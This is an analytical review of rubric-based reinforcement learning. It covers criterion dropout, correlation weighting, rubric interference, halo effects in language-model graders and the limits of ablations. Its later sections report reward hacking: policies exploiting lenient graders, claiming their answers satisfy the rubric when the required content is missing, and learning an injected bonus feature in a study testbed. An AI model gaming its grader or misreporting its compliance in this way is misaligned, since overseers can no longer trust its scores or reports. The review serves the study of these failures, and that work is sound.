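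The score on the training prompts is the more interesting result for ablations. It covers the full rubric because the training grader still judged the masked criteria. With half of the criteria masked at each step, the largest medical model scored 97.6%, compared with 98.0% without dropout. The science model scored 95.7%, compared with 94.8%. Across all sizes and subjects, dropout lowered this score by at most 0.6 points.

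The 600 steps covered the training prompts only about 1.3 times, so at 50% dropout roughly two in five individual criteria never counted towards the reward. The policy presumably learned to satisfy them because similar requirements counted on other prompts. This supports the earlier point that removing one line from one prompt's rubric would have no measurable effect. However, the training grader accepted almost everything by then, so the measure leaves little room for differences.

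Under dropout, a requirement that recurs across prompts still counts about half of the time, so these results do not mean that developers could permanently delete half of the rubric. If a share $f$ of the criteria is dropped, an answer's advantage before standardising, averaged over all possible masks, is $1-f$ times its usual value. Dropout therefore adds noise without changing the average direction of the update. The noise is greatest for answers that depend on a single criterion. An advantage that rests on one 4-point criterion has four times the variance of an equal advantage that rests on four 1-point criteria. Yang and colleagues suggest, as an intuition rather than an established mechanism, that this slows down shortcuts aimed at single criteria. A leave-one-out ablation removes the same criterion throughout training, so its effect does not average out.

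Random removal may also have a limit. On the medical test, the largest model's reference score was above the no-dropout result at every dropout rate from 20% to 50%, but at 60% it fell to 27.7%, half a point below the no-dropout result. Yang and colleagues think the remaining criteria no longer covered every aspect of a good answer. The added noise can't explain the fall, because its variance is proportional to $f(1-f)$, which is almost the same at 60% as at 50%. The fall could be due to chance, since there was only one run at 60% and half a point is well within the variation between runs.

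### Removing near-copies together

When a rubric contains several copies of a requirement, dropping criteria independently usually leaves at least one copy in place. If each criterion has probability $f$ of being dropped, the chance of removing all $r$ copies is $f^r$. When $f$ is 50%, this is 25% for two copies and 12.5% for three. Block dropout drops or keeps all the copies together, so it removes the requirement with probability $f$.

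One of the science rubrics has 16 criteria for a question where the task is to find the probability that a die shows neither a multiple of 5 nor an odd number. Three of the criteria overlap. One requires dividing the favourable outcomes by all outcomes, another requires the formula for doing so, and a third requires the result, 1/2. Dropping 8 of the 16 criteria at random removes all three only 10% of the time.

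Yang and colleagues build the blocks from the wording alone. A small language model turns each criterion into a vector, and two criteria go in the same block if their vectors are similar enough. This grouping is imperfect. In the elbow-injury rubric, the two criteria on the peak age end up in different blocks, so dropping one block leaves a near-copy of its age criterion in the other. The first block also contains a separate requirement about the medical name of the injury.

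To measure how much information about the dropped criteria remains, the paper defines leakage as the average of each dropped criterion's highest verdict correlation with any remaining criterion. A leakage of 100% would mean that every dropped criterion correlated perfectly with one that remained. At a dropout rate of 50%, leakage among criteria with varying verdicts was 41% under independent dropping and 7% under block dropping.

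The lower figure is a best case because Yang and colleagues calculated it with blocks built from the verdict correlations, which almost guaranteed a large fall. They also used only eight prompts with 16 rollouts each. The blocks used in training were built from the text and may leak more. On the same data, independently dropping half of the criteria removed only 20% of the variation in reward, compared with the 50% it would have removed if the criteria had been uncorrelated.

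In training, block dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than independent dropout for all three model sizes in both subjects. The 2.8-point difference, for the 4-billion-parameter medical model, is less reliable than it looks because it compares only the later of two runs for each method. In the earlier runs, independent dropout scored 1.1 points higher. Averaging both pairs of runs reduces block dropout's advantage to about 0.9 points.

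### Giving correlated criteria less weight

Instead of removing copies, a reward can count them less. *MatrixReward* does this separately for each group of rollouts. A grader compares every pair of rollouts on each criterion, which gives each rollout a win rate per criterion. The method then calculates

$$d_k = \sigma_k \sum_{l \neq k} (1-\rho_{kl})$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the spread of the win rates on criterion $k$, after rescaling them to run from 0 to 1, and $\rho_{kl}$ is their correlation with the win rates on criterion $l$. Dividing by the sum of all the $d_k$ gives the criterion's weight. A further step blends this weight with the written one, but changes nothing when all written weights are equal.

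In the rubric with the copied criterion, A and A2 correlate perfectly with each other and not at all with B. A and A2 each get a weight of 25%, and B gets 50%. Emergency advice and home treatment therefore have the same total weight, as they would without the copy.

This correction makes a leave-one-out ablation even less informative. If the reward were a weighted average of the win rates, removing A would shift its weight to A2. Emergency advice would raise an answer's advantage by 1.41 with or without A, so A would appear to have no effect.

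The actual method rewards a rollout for being close to the best observed results and far from the worst, using Euclidean distance. Two copies of a requirement weighted 0.25 each contribute a distance proportional to $\sqrt{0.25^2+0.25^2}$, or about 0.35, while a single criterion weighted 0.5 contributes 0.5, so splitting a requirement into two copies reduces its influence. In the example, emergency advice raises the advantage by 1.15 with both copies and by 1.41 after one is removed, using the same standard deviation as before. An ablation would therefore suggest that A discourages the behaviour it asks for. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) treats weighting and aggregation as separate choices that developers can combine freely, but an ablation's result depends on the combination.

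The discount also doesn't distinguish criteria that repeat each other from criteria that merely tend to go together in good answers. The correlation estimates it relies on are noisy too. With only eight rollouts, two unrelated criteria will show a correlation stronger than 0.4, positive or negative, roughly a third of the time.

Qwen3-8B averaged 63.0 on four writing and question-answering benchmarks after training with *MatrixReward*. It averaged 60.2 with the written weights alone, and 61.5 with weights based on the spread of the win rates but not their correlations. Accounting for overlap may therefore have added about 1.6 points, although *MatrixReward* and the spread-based weights also measure spread differently. The rubrics had only three to five criteria, and the instructions for writing them prohibited duplicates, so there was probably little repetition to correct. The same method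 averaged 57.9 when the grader scored each answer separately, so most of the improvement over ordinary rewards came from comparing answers in pairs, which takes 112 grader calls per group instead of 8.

### Reasons to keep near-duplicates

Rubric designers disagree about whether to remove overlap. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) tells its rubric-writing model to remove criteria that add almost nothing to what the others can distinguish. In *Many Voices, One Reward*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ask a language model to write criteria from the perspectives of a user, a subject expert, an educator, an AI researcher and a linguist, and they remove only criteria with identical wording. They argue that if several roles independently produce similar criteria, the requirement is probably important and should count for more.

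To test this choice, they had a language model merge overlapping criteria and remove conflicting ones, then used the original and merged rubrics to pick the best of several answers. The merged rubrics were less accurate with all five grader models, by 5 to 15 points on one benchmark and by 8 to 15 on another. This does not show that repetition itself helped, because the merging step also deleted conflicting criteria and may have lost useful details. A fairer comparison would merge only true duplicates and give each merged criterion their combined weight. The experiment also measured only how well the rubrics judge existing answers and did not train any policies on the merged rubrics.

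Fu and colleagues also left out one role at a time, and accuracy usually changed only moderately. When they used the criteria from only one role, the smallest model's accuracy on the first benchmark was between 33.0% and 37.8%, compared with 51.2% when they used all five. No role can therefore replace the other four, but the roles overlap enough that the effect of removing one can understate how much it contributes.

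## Does removing a criterion change how the grader scores the others?

The examples of overlap assumed that removing one criterion doesn't change the verdicts on the others. This is true when programs check the criteria or when a language model grades each one separately. But in some training runs, the grader reads the whole rubric at once, so deleting one criterion changes the text it reads before giving every other verdict.

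### One call per criterion or one for the whole rubric

In per-criterion grading, the grader receives the question, the answer and one criterion, and returns one verdict, so a rubric with seven criteria takes seven calls. In whole-rubric grading, the grader reads all seven criteria in one prompt and returns seven verdicts, often with a short analysis of each. Rao and Callison-Burch designed Autorubric to grade each criterion in its own call because they consider mixing criteria a known failure of language-model graders. Rubric dropout uses whole-rubric grading.

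*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared grading each criterion in a separate call with grading the criteria together, using three inexpensive graders and about 5,000 verdicts in each mode. Separate grading took 4.9 times as many calls but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, mainly because the graders write an explanation for every criterion in either mode.

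To see how the mode affects an ablation, let $g_k(\mathcal R)$ be the verdict on criterion $k$ when the grader reads rubric $\mathcal R$. If the reward is a plain sum, removing criterion $j$ changes an answer's total by

$$-\,w_j\,g_j(\mathcal R)\;+\;\sum_{k\neq j} w_k\,\bigl[g_k(\mathcal R\setminus j)-g_k(\mathcal R)\bigr]$$

Masking produces only the first term, because the grader still reads the full rubric. Deletion produces both terms when the grader reads the whole rubric in one call. With per-criterion grading, the second term is zero apart from random variation, so masking and deletion are equivalent.

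GRPO compares rollouts with one another, so the second term matters only if it differs between them. It usually will, because a grader that becomes slightly more lenient on a yes-or-no criterion tends to change its verdict only on borderline answers.

### How far the other verdicts move

Researchers at Peking University and Tencent measured these shifts in *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026). They use "rubric interference" to mean that the grader's verdict on one criterion changes depending on which other criteria are shown with it. They test for it by grading a criterion alone and then with the rest of the rubric, comparing smaller and larger sets of criteria, reordering the list, and adding criteria from unrelated conversations.

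The table compares grading each criterion separately with grading the whole rubric at once, using the same answers. HealthBench criteria are either met or unmet, while ResearchQA criteria have five possible scores. Any difference in score counts as a change.

| Grader | HealthBench, verdicts unchanged | HealthBench, answers with no change | ResearchQA, verdicts unchanged | ResearchQA, answers with no change |
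|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.9% | 22% | 77.4% | 22% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4% | 34% | 76.8% | 23% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.7% | 36% | 72.0% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.3% | 8% | 71.1% | 12% |

For Qwen3-32B, only 36% of the medical answers kept all their verdicts, although just 11% of the individual verdicts changed. If each verdict had an independent 11% chance of changing, a rubric with eight or nine criteria would keep all its verdicts 34% to 38% of the time, which is consistent with the observed 36%. The researchers also conclude that the changes are scattered over many criteria rather than concentrated in a few difficult ones. Setting aside a handful of unreliable criteria therefore wouldn't avoid the problem. The percentages are rough because the medical test set contained only about 50 conversations.

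Random variation does not explain the changes, because the graders gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when they repeated an evaluation. But in the main tests, the graders always output the most likely next token, so even a close decision could come out the same way every time and still flip after a small change to the prompt.

Reordering the criteria changed about 10% of Qwen3-32B's medical verdicts, and adding irrelevant criteria changed about 11%. Switching between per-criterion and whole-rubric grading had only a slightly larger effect. Much of the interference may therefore come from changes to the list itself, regardless of the other criteria's content. Deleting a criterion also moves every later one up a place, which could change their verdicts even if their subjects are unrelated.

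The effect of rubric length depended on the benchmark. On ResearchQA, the average shift in Qwen3-32B's scores grew from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight. On HealthBench, 89.5% of the model's verdicts stayed the same with two criteria and 88.4% with eight, so most of the change came from adding the first extra criterion.

One likely reason removing a criterion could change the other scores is that the grader writes its analyses in order and can draw on earlier ones. In ten ResearchQA examples, when Qwen3-14B analyzed the second criterion, about 17% of its measured attention (the model's internal weighting of other text) went to its analysis of the first. Deleting the first criterion would also remove that analysis.

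Interference can also change individual scores without changing the total. In one example, Qwen3-14B graded an answer to a business ethics question, giving 3 for comprehension, 3 for factuality and 4 for readability when it graded them separately. When it graded them together, comprehension rose to 4 and factuality fell to 2. The total was 10 both times, so the reward would have been the same, but an analysis of which criteria earned the points would have differed for comprehension and factuality.

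A grader may also find more faults when it has fewer criteria. In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked graders to find faults in role-playing dialogues that had up to 20 known faults. When the graders judged all dimensions at once, they reported at most about 15. Judging one dimension at a time removed this limit, but the graders then reported one or two faults even in dialogues that had none. If a similar limit exists during training, deleting a criterion could make the grader stricter on the remaining ones.

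### A checklist whose answers stayed the same

Another experiment, in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026), found almost no interference. The team created 12 fictional cloud-computing environments with planted security problems, along with correct and flawed reports on each. Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered yes-or-no checks about the reports, such as whether a report located the exposed payroll data in the right storage account. The checklists had 2, 4 or 6 handwritten checks, or 4, 8 or 12 generated ones, and the longer lists included every check from the shorter ones.

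The grader changed its answer to the same check in 2.1% to 3.5% of cases when the length of the checklist changed. Rerunning an identical checklist changed 0% to 3.2% of answers, so changing the length had little or no effect beyond the ordinary variation between runs.

Asgari and colleagues also used the grader's stored answers to calculate how revised checklists would perform, which is similar to masking. They then had the grader apply several of these checklists from scratch, as it would after a deletion. The results differed by at most 4.2 percentage points, or one report in a set of 24.

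Several differences between the experiments could explain why their results disagree:

- The security checks were concrete, and the grader could verify them against an inventory. Many medical and research criteria require more judgment, which leaves more borderline verdicts.
- The Claude grader returned only Yes or No for each check, so it wrote no analyses that could influence later answers. The graders in the interference study wrote an analysis before each verdict.
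- Asgari and colleagues shortened their checklists from the end, so every remaining check kept its place and the same checks came before it. Deleting a criterion from the middle would change both.
- They never graded a check alone. Each call covered up to 12 reports, so even with two checks per report, the grader could see about 24 checks. If most of the change comes with the first additional criterion, as on HealthBench, this experiment would miss it.

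The Claude grader was also a newer model, although greater size did not consistently help within the Qwen family, where Qwen3-32B changed fewer medical verdicts than Qwen3-8B but more research scores. A medical rubric whose grader writes an analysis for each criterion is closer to the interference study's conditions, while a list of factual checks answered only yes or no is closer to the security experiment.

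### Training a grader to ignore the other criteria

The paper on interference between criteria also proposes a remedy, Self-Anchored Rubric Alignment (SARA), which trains the grader without human labels. The grader first evaluates an answer against the whole rubric. A slowly updated copy of the grader then processes the analysis of each criterion, given only that criterion. Training moves the grader's token probabilities closer to the copy's, while a second loss term preserves the output format. The method also shuffles the criteria and sometimes adds irrelevant ones.

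SARA worked best on ResearchQA, where the share of answers with no changed scores rose from 22% to 59% for Qwen3-8B and from 25% to 42% for Qwen3-32B. On HealthBench, it rose from 22% to 34% for Qwen3-8B and stayed at 36% for Qwen3-32B. Even after training, roughly two thirds of the HealthBench answers had at least one score that depended on the grading mode. SARA also helped less when the grader reasoned freely before scoring, because it was harder to tell which part of the reasoning belonged to which criterion.

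More consistent verdicts were not always more accurate. Before training, Qwen3-8B's verdicts on HealthBench agreed with those of GPT-4.1, a stronger model, 77.3% of the time when it graded the whole rubric and 72.9% when it graded criteria separately. After training, its whole-rubric agreement was 73.1%. If GPT-4.1 was right, SARA was training Qwen3-8B to imitate its own less accurate verdicts on separate criteria. For the other three models, whole-rubric agreement rose by 0.4 to 2.9 points.

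### Which way of grading is more accurate

Comparisons with human judgments do not show a general advantage for grading the whole rubric at once or for grading each criterion separately. Rao and Callison-Burch tested three graders on nine sets of human-scored answers, for 27 comparisons. Four showed a clear difference, 16 showed almost none, and seven were inconclusive. Whole-rubric grading raised two graders' accuracy by about 6 points on essays by English learners. It lowered one grader's accuracy by 5.3 points on long answers to general questions, and another's by 4.5 points on chatbot replies.

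Such averages can hide opposite effects on different criteria. When GPT-5.6 Luna read the whole rubric for the learner essays, its average accuracy improved, but its accuracy rose from 7.8% to 19.4% on phraseology and fell from 44.6% to 32.6% on cohesion. An ablation that relied on its cohesion score could therefore give a different result depending on whether the grader read the whole rubric.

In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had people compare 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages on five criteria, including truthfulness and naturalness. They measured how well 12 graders agreed with people using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to each possible verdict (first response, second response, or tie). When the graders gave only verdicts, judging each criterion in a separate call instead of all together lowered their average score by only 0.2 points. When they also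 had to give reasons, separate calls lowered it by 3.0 points, and every grader did worse. In *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tests graders on tasks involving images, judging all criteria together affected models differently, and GPT-4o did clearly worse.

Grading each criterion in a separate call is therefore useful in an ablation because it keeps the other criteria out of the prompt, even if the verdicts are no more accurate. But the grader's overall impression of the answer can still affect every verdict.

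### Halo in language-model graders

Halo is a rater's tendency to let an overall impression, or a judgment on one criterion, influence the scores on others. Researchers described it in human raters more than a century ago. A simple correlation between scores cannot measure halo, because good writers tend to do well on several criteria. Residual halo is the correlation that remains after a statistical model accounts for the real quality of each piece of writing.

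Sunkavalli (2026, *LLM Judges as Raters*) measured residual halo in an essay-scoring audit with hypotheses and methods fixed before data collection. Twelve graders each scored 977 Portuguese practice essays three times on the five competencies of Brazil's national secondary-school exam, giving all five scores in one call. A statistical model then predicted each score from the essay's overall quality, the grader's severity and the competency's difficulty.

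If $e_c$ is the standardised gap between the actual and predicted scores for competency $c$, a grader's residual halo is the average correlation over the ten pairs of competencies:

$$H=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{c<d}\mathrm{Corr}(e_c,e_d)$$

This number rises when a grader that scores an essay unexpectedly high on one competency also tends to do the same on the others. The mean was 0.26, and the graders ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Some of this correlation may be real, because two competencies can be related in ways that a single measure of essay quality does not capture.

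The result of comparing the graders with people depends on the method. The audit's original plan was to compare the graders with trained human raters who had scored different essays, written in English, on different traits. After seeing the result, Sunkavalli had the graders score those English essays on the traits the raters had used, and fitted one model to both sets of scores.

| Comparison | Language-model graders | Trained human raters |
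|---|---|---|
| Original plan, different essays | 0.15 to 0.49 | 0.00 to 0.07 on one essay set, 0.26 on another |
| Same essays, first set | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Same essays, second set | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

In the original comparison, the graders seemed to have more halo than people on average. On the same essays, no grader had more than the worse of the two human raters. The human halo estimates also rose sharply even though the human scores had not changed, probably because language models supplied most of the scores in the combined model, so its estimate of quality reflected their opinions. A person with a different overall opinion of an essay would then differ from the combined model's predictions in the same direction on every trait, which counts as halo. Sunkavalli considers the comparison with people unresolved.

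Scoring each competency in a separate call reduced halo but did not eliminate it. In a later test, six inexpensive graders scored 125 of the Portuguese essays this way. Their median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with decreases for five of the six. About half of the measured halo seems to come from scoring the competencies together. The rest may come from the grader's overall assessment of the essay, which it can make in any call, or from real relationships between the competencies.

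Li and colleagues call this tendency criteria entanglement bias. They tested whether a language model could exploit it by rewriting answers while trying to preserve their meaning. A rewrite succeeded if the score rose by at least a fixed amount. In creative writing, rewrites succeeded 19% to 38% of the time across five graders, while unaltered answers met the same threshold 4% to 19% of the time. In role-playing, the rates were 9% to 28% for rewrites and 4% to 15% for unaltered answers, though GPT-4o-mini's rate was lower for rewrites.

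The effect may be weaker in role-playing because the scoring method there deducts points for specific faults in each dimension independently. But the two tasks also used different thresholds for success. The experiment measured how much the score rose, not which verdicts changed, so some rewrites may have scored higher because they improved the answer.

### What masking leaves behind

A grader with a halo effect can still reward a behaviour after an experimenter masks the criterion for it. Suppose a rubric has two equally weighted criteria, "accurate" and "well organised", each scored from 0 to 1. The policy produces four answers, one for each combination of the two qualities. The grader scores organisation correctly, but when scoring accuracy it gives 0.7 for real accuracy and 0.3 for good organisation. A well-organised but inaccurate answer therefore gets 0.3 for accuracy.

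The table shows how much each quality raises an answer's advantage when the other stays the same. The last row covers a hypothetical case in which deleting "well organised" halves the halo, so that the accuracy score gives a weight of 0.85 to accuracy and 0.15 to organisation.

| Grader | Rubric | Advantage gained by organisation | Advantage gained by accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No halo | Both criteria | 1.41 | 1.41 |
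| No halo | "Well organised" masked or deleted | 0 | 2.00 |
| Halo | Both criteria | 1.76 | 0.95 |
| Halo | "Well organised" masked | 0.79 | 1.84 |
| Halo | "Well organised" deleted | 0.35 | 1.97 |

After masking, organisation keeps 45% of its original advantage through the accuracy score. A model trained with this reward might keep writing tidy answers, and the experimenter might conclude that the masked criterion contributed little to this habit. The two scores would also correlate at 0.39, which could look like real overlap even though accuracy and organisation are unrelated in these answers.

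In this example, deletion removes more of the reward for organisation than masking does, but it also changes how the grader scores accuracy. Masking therefore isolates the effect of the criterion's own points, while deletion shows what would happen if a developer dropped the criterion from the rubric. Even when each criterion is graded separately, any halo effect left in the accuracy score still rewards good organisation.

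## Does the model learn what a criterion says or what the grader accepts?

In a halo effect, a grader rewards a behaviour through criteria that do not mention it. A grader can also misjudge a criterion that it reads on its own, and pass answers that do not meet it. Training makes the behaviour the grader accepts more common, whether or not it matches the criterion's wording. Removing the criterion then removes that behaviour, which an experimenter could easily mistake for the behaviour the criterion describes.

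### How often graders pass answers they should fail

Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model four times, using a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) on both medical and science questions. The strong grader costs considerably more to run. Their reference panel was GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

They chose these graders by comparing several candidates' verdicts with the panel's majority verdict on 2,000 answers from the untrained model. The table gives each kind of error as a share of all verdicts.

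| Grader | Medical, wrongly passed | Medical, wrongly failed | Science, wrongly passed | Science, wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0% | 4.5% | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Wrong passes matter more than these percentages suggest, because the untrained model meets few criteria. On science questions, the panel gave that model about 30% of the available reward. If it also met 30% of the criteria, about 44% of GPT-4o-mini's passes were wrong before training, compared with 17% for GPT-OSS-120B.

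Random grading errors would only weaken a criterion's influence, but a policy can exploit errors that depend on how an answer is written. To measure this, Mahmoud and colleagues checked every 25 steps which criteria the policy had newly met according to its training grader. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With the weak training grader, GPT-4o-mini, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. The rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points for larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical questions with the weak grader.

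The rise may overstate how much more the policy exploited the grader. Borderline verdicts flip between checkpoints even when the policy has learned nothing, and once real improvement slows, these flips make up a larger share of the new passes. But the overall scores also diverged. The weak grader's medical reward kept rising, while the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36 by step 450. On HealthBench, the same policy rose from 21.4% to a peak of 29.3%, then fell to 27.7%. The policy trained with the strong grader reached 31.6%.

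Yang and colleagues trained with the same weak grader and found that almost all of its errors were passing criteria it should have failed. Judged against their reference grader, the weak grader wrongly failed only 2.5% of the test criteria after 600 steps of medical training without dropout. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit.

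Not all graders are this lenient. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B agreed with human annotators on 89.3% of 664 criteria, using rollouts from throughout training. It agreed about as often with Mahmoud and colleagues' panel on answers from an untrained model, so there is no obvious sign that the policy had learned to fool the grader. Goel and colleagues found that three language-model graders were stricter than human experts when judging whether research plans met their criteria.

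The panel is also an imperfect reference. Mahmoud and colleagues compared it with medical and science experts using macro-F1, where 100 is perfect agreement. Its members scored between 79 and 81, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. Requiring unanimity did not bring the panel closer to the experts. An expert might therefore have allowed some of the passes counted as exploitation.

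### What a wrong pass does to an ablation

GPT-5.4 diagnosed 53,447 of these wrong passes, and a smaller model sorted the diagnoses into three types. The table illustrates each type with a criterion about the feverish child or the bicarbonate dose.

| Failure | Share | Example criterion | Answer that passes anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit for a compound criterion | 36.0% | Says when to seek emergency care and lists the warning signs | Says when to seek emergency care but lists no signs |
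| Treating implied content as stated | 34.6% | Explains why only a partial correction comes first | Recommends a small first dose but gives no reason |
| Imprecise matching | 29.4% | Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | Discusses bicarbonate dosing but recommends another amount |

In the fever example, training would encourage answers to say when to seek emergency care, but not to list the warning signs. An experimenter who removed the criterion would find no effect if they counted warning signs, and might wrongly conclude that the criterion had taught both behaviours if they counted only the emergency advice.

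When a grader treats implied content as stated, two criteria can overlap even if their wording does not. If the grader infers the explanation from the small dose, the explanation criterion rewards the dose a second time. Removing that criterion would leave explanations as rare as before and might barely affect the dose, because the dosing criterion would remain. The explanation criterion would look redundant, even though no other criterion requires an explanation.

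When the grader matches responses to criteria imprecisely, the policy learns to mention a subject rather than get it right. For example, one general paragraph on bicarbonate dosing might satisfy several criteria. If any one of them were removed, the others would still reward the paragraph, so neither it nor the accuracy of the dose would change much.

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was similar across graders, subjects and stages of training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this similarity as a sign that the failures come from basic limits of rubric grading. However, GPT-5.4 was on the panel and also diagnosed the errors, so the way it interprets criteria may have made the mix look more uniform.

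### The behaviour depends on the grader

Graders with similar accuracy can make different mistakes. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) had people check 2,458 criteria against research reports and the logs of coding agents, then tested 18 graders on the same material. The best grader's balanced accuracy, which counts met and unmet criteria equally, was 94.7% on reports and 89.4% on coding. But the errors of three leading graders overlapped by only 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on coding. Changing the grader could change what a model learns from a criterion, even if the criterion's wording and the overall error rate stay the same.

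In one case, a criterion required the agent to write to the user in Chinese. The grader, DeepSeek V4 Pro, passed an agent that wrote in English because the user had written in English. A policy trained on such verdicts would learn to match the user's language, and researchers reading the ablation would attribute that habit to a criterion that requires Chinese.

Graders can also demand more than a criterion requires. Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer that described a software filter, because the answer did not explicitly call the filter a necessary safeguard. Training on verdicts like this could teach the policy to add phrasing that no criterion requires.

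Repeating the evaluation and taking the majority verdict does not fix consistent mistakes. GPT-OSS-120B was wrong more often than right on about a fifth of the coding criteria. On these criteria, a single verdict was correct 10.5% of the time, and the majority verdict from nine runs was never correct.

Some policies learn to raise their scores by claiming to meet the criteria. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a policy that increasingly claimed its answers satisfied the rubric, even when the requested derivation or explanation was missing. When another grader rescored the flagged answers with instructions not to reward such claims alone, the score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. By step 600, all eight rollouts received full marks on 41.2% of prompts, so no criterion could distinguish between rollouts on those prompts.

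*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) compares how often policies trained on different rubric rewards end their answers with a summary or self-assessment. On 541 instruction-following prompts, the untrained model did so 10 times, a policy trained on the Rubric-RM reward 17 times, and a policy trained on the Rubric-ARM reward 133 times. The Rubric-ARM policy claimed in 56 of those endings that its answer complied with the instructions, yet it failed 63% of the capitalization constraints.

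If claiming to comply raises an answer's score on many criteria at once, it hides the effect of removing any one of them, just as overlap between criteria does.

### Testing whether the policy has learned the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues also measured learning without using a grader. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled ten answers to each question, and calculated how likely the same policy was to write those answers with and without the rubric in view. If $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token of an answer $o$ to a question $x$, the measure is

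$$\Delta = \text{average of}\;\bigl[\ell(o \mid x) - \ell(o \mid x, \text{rubric})\bigr]$$

This measure compares how likely the answers are when the policy can and can't see the rubric. It is normally negative, because the answers are more likely with the rubric, and it approaches zero as the policy comes to answer as if it had read the rubric. In all four runs, its correlation with the panel's score during training was between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak grader, it stopped improving partway through training, even though the training reward kept rising.

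The policy could follow most of the criteria when it saw them. On medical questions, even the untrained model scored 0.75 from the panel when given the rubric. Without the rubric, its score never rose above 0.38 during training with the weak grader. Part of this gap exists because a rubric can contain the answer. For example, a model that reads "about 150 mEq over the first four hours" doesn't need to work out the dose.

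### Criteria that reward adding things

An accurate grader still cannot penalise faults that the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from before and after medical training with the strong grader. Judging by the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric:

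| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

One likely cause is the balance of the rubrics. A language model classified 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Presence-based criteria, which require an answer to contain something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight. Absence-based criteria, which require an answer to avoid errors or other faults, carried 8.6%. During training, the satisfaction rate rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for presence-based criteria and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for absence-based ones. The rate rose most for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Average answer length rose from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

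The lower rating for factual correctness may largely result from this extra length. Among answers to the same question, those that met more presence-based criteria made more claims and more incorrect claims, but the share of claims that were incorrect hardly changed. The judges were instructed to count errors, so a long answer would score lower than a short one with the same error rate.

The same policy's answers also became more complete and less concise on HealthBench questions, but their overall rating fell by 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 on the original questions. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this fits with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, where 22.5% of the weight is absence-based. But the policy never trained on those rubrics, so their balance cannot explain why the rating, which was made without a rubric, fell less.

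Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational and suggest reweighting categories or adding criteria for specific faults as the next step. They ran each setting only once. The later paper *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* kept the criteria fixed and found that the aggregation rule caused part of a similar decline.

These off-target effects would be hard to trace to any one criterion. The rubrics have about 26 criteria per prompt, and if each encourages another sentence or two, removing one will barely shorten the answers. A leave-one-out ablation could therefore show little effect on length from any single criterion, even though together the criteria made the answers too long. Removing a whole category, such as safety disclaimers, and measuring answer length as well as disclaimers would be more informative.

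### Adding one known preference to the reward

With an ordinary rubric, nobody knows exactly what the grader is rewarding. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by running an ablation in reverse. In their testbed, CHERRL, one grader scores each answer on the ordinary rubric. A separate grader checks for a single unrelated feature, and its verdict $b$, which is 1 or 0, adds a bonus to the reward:

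$$R = R_{\text{rubric}} + 0.5\,b$$

They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions. On each, they tested four features: particular words or phrases, well-wishing phrases, self-praise and a fixed format. The rubric grader's prompt does not include the added preference, so the preference cannot alter the grader's verdicts that way.

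The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings. Wang and colleagues date the start of exploitation to the first step at which both the average bonus and the feature's frequency among high-scoring answers pass set thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result. The last column below gives the trained model's score on IFBench (an instruction-following test) for VerInstruct and on HealthBench for the medical runs.

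| Training data | Rewarded feature | Onset (step) | Early odds ratio | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | None | – | – | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| VerInstruct | Well-wishing | None | – | – |
| HealthBench | None | – | – | 47.4 |
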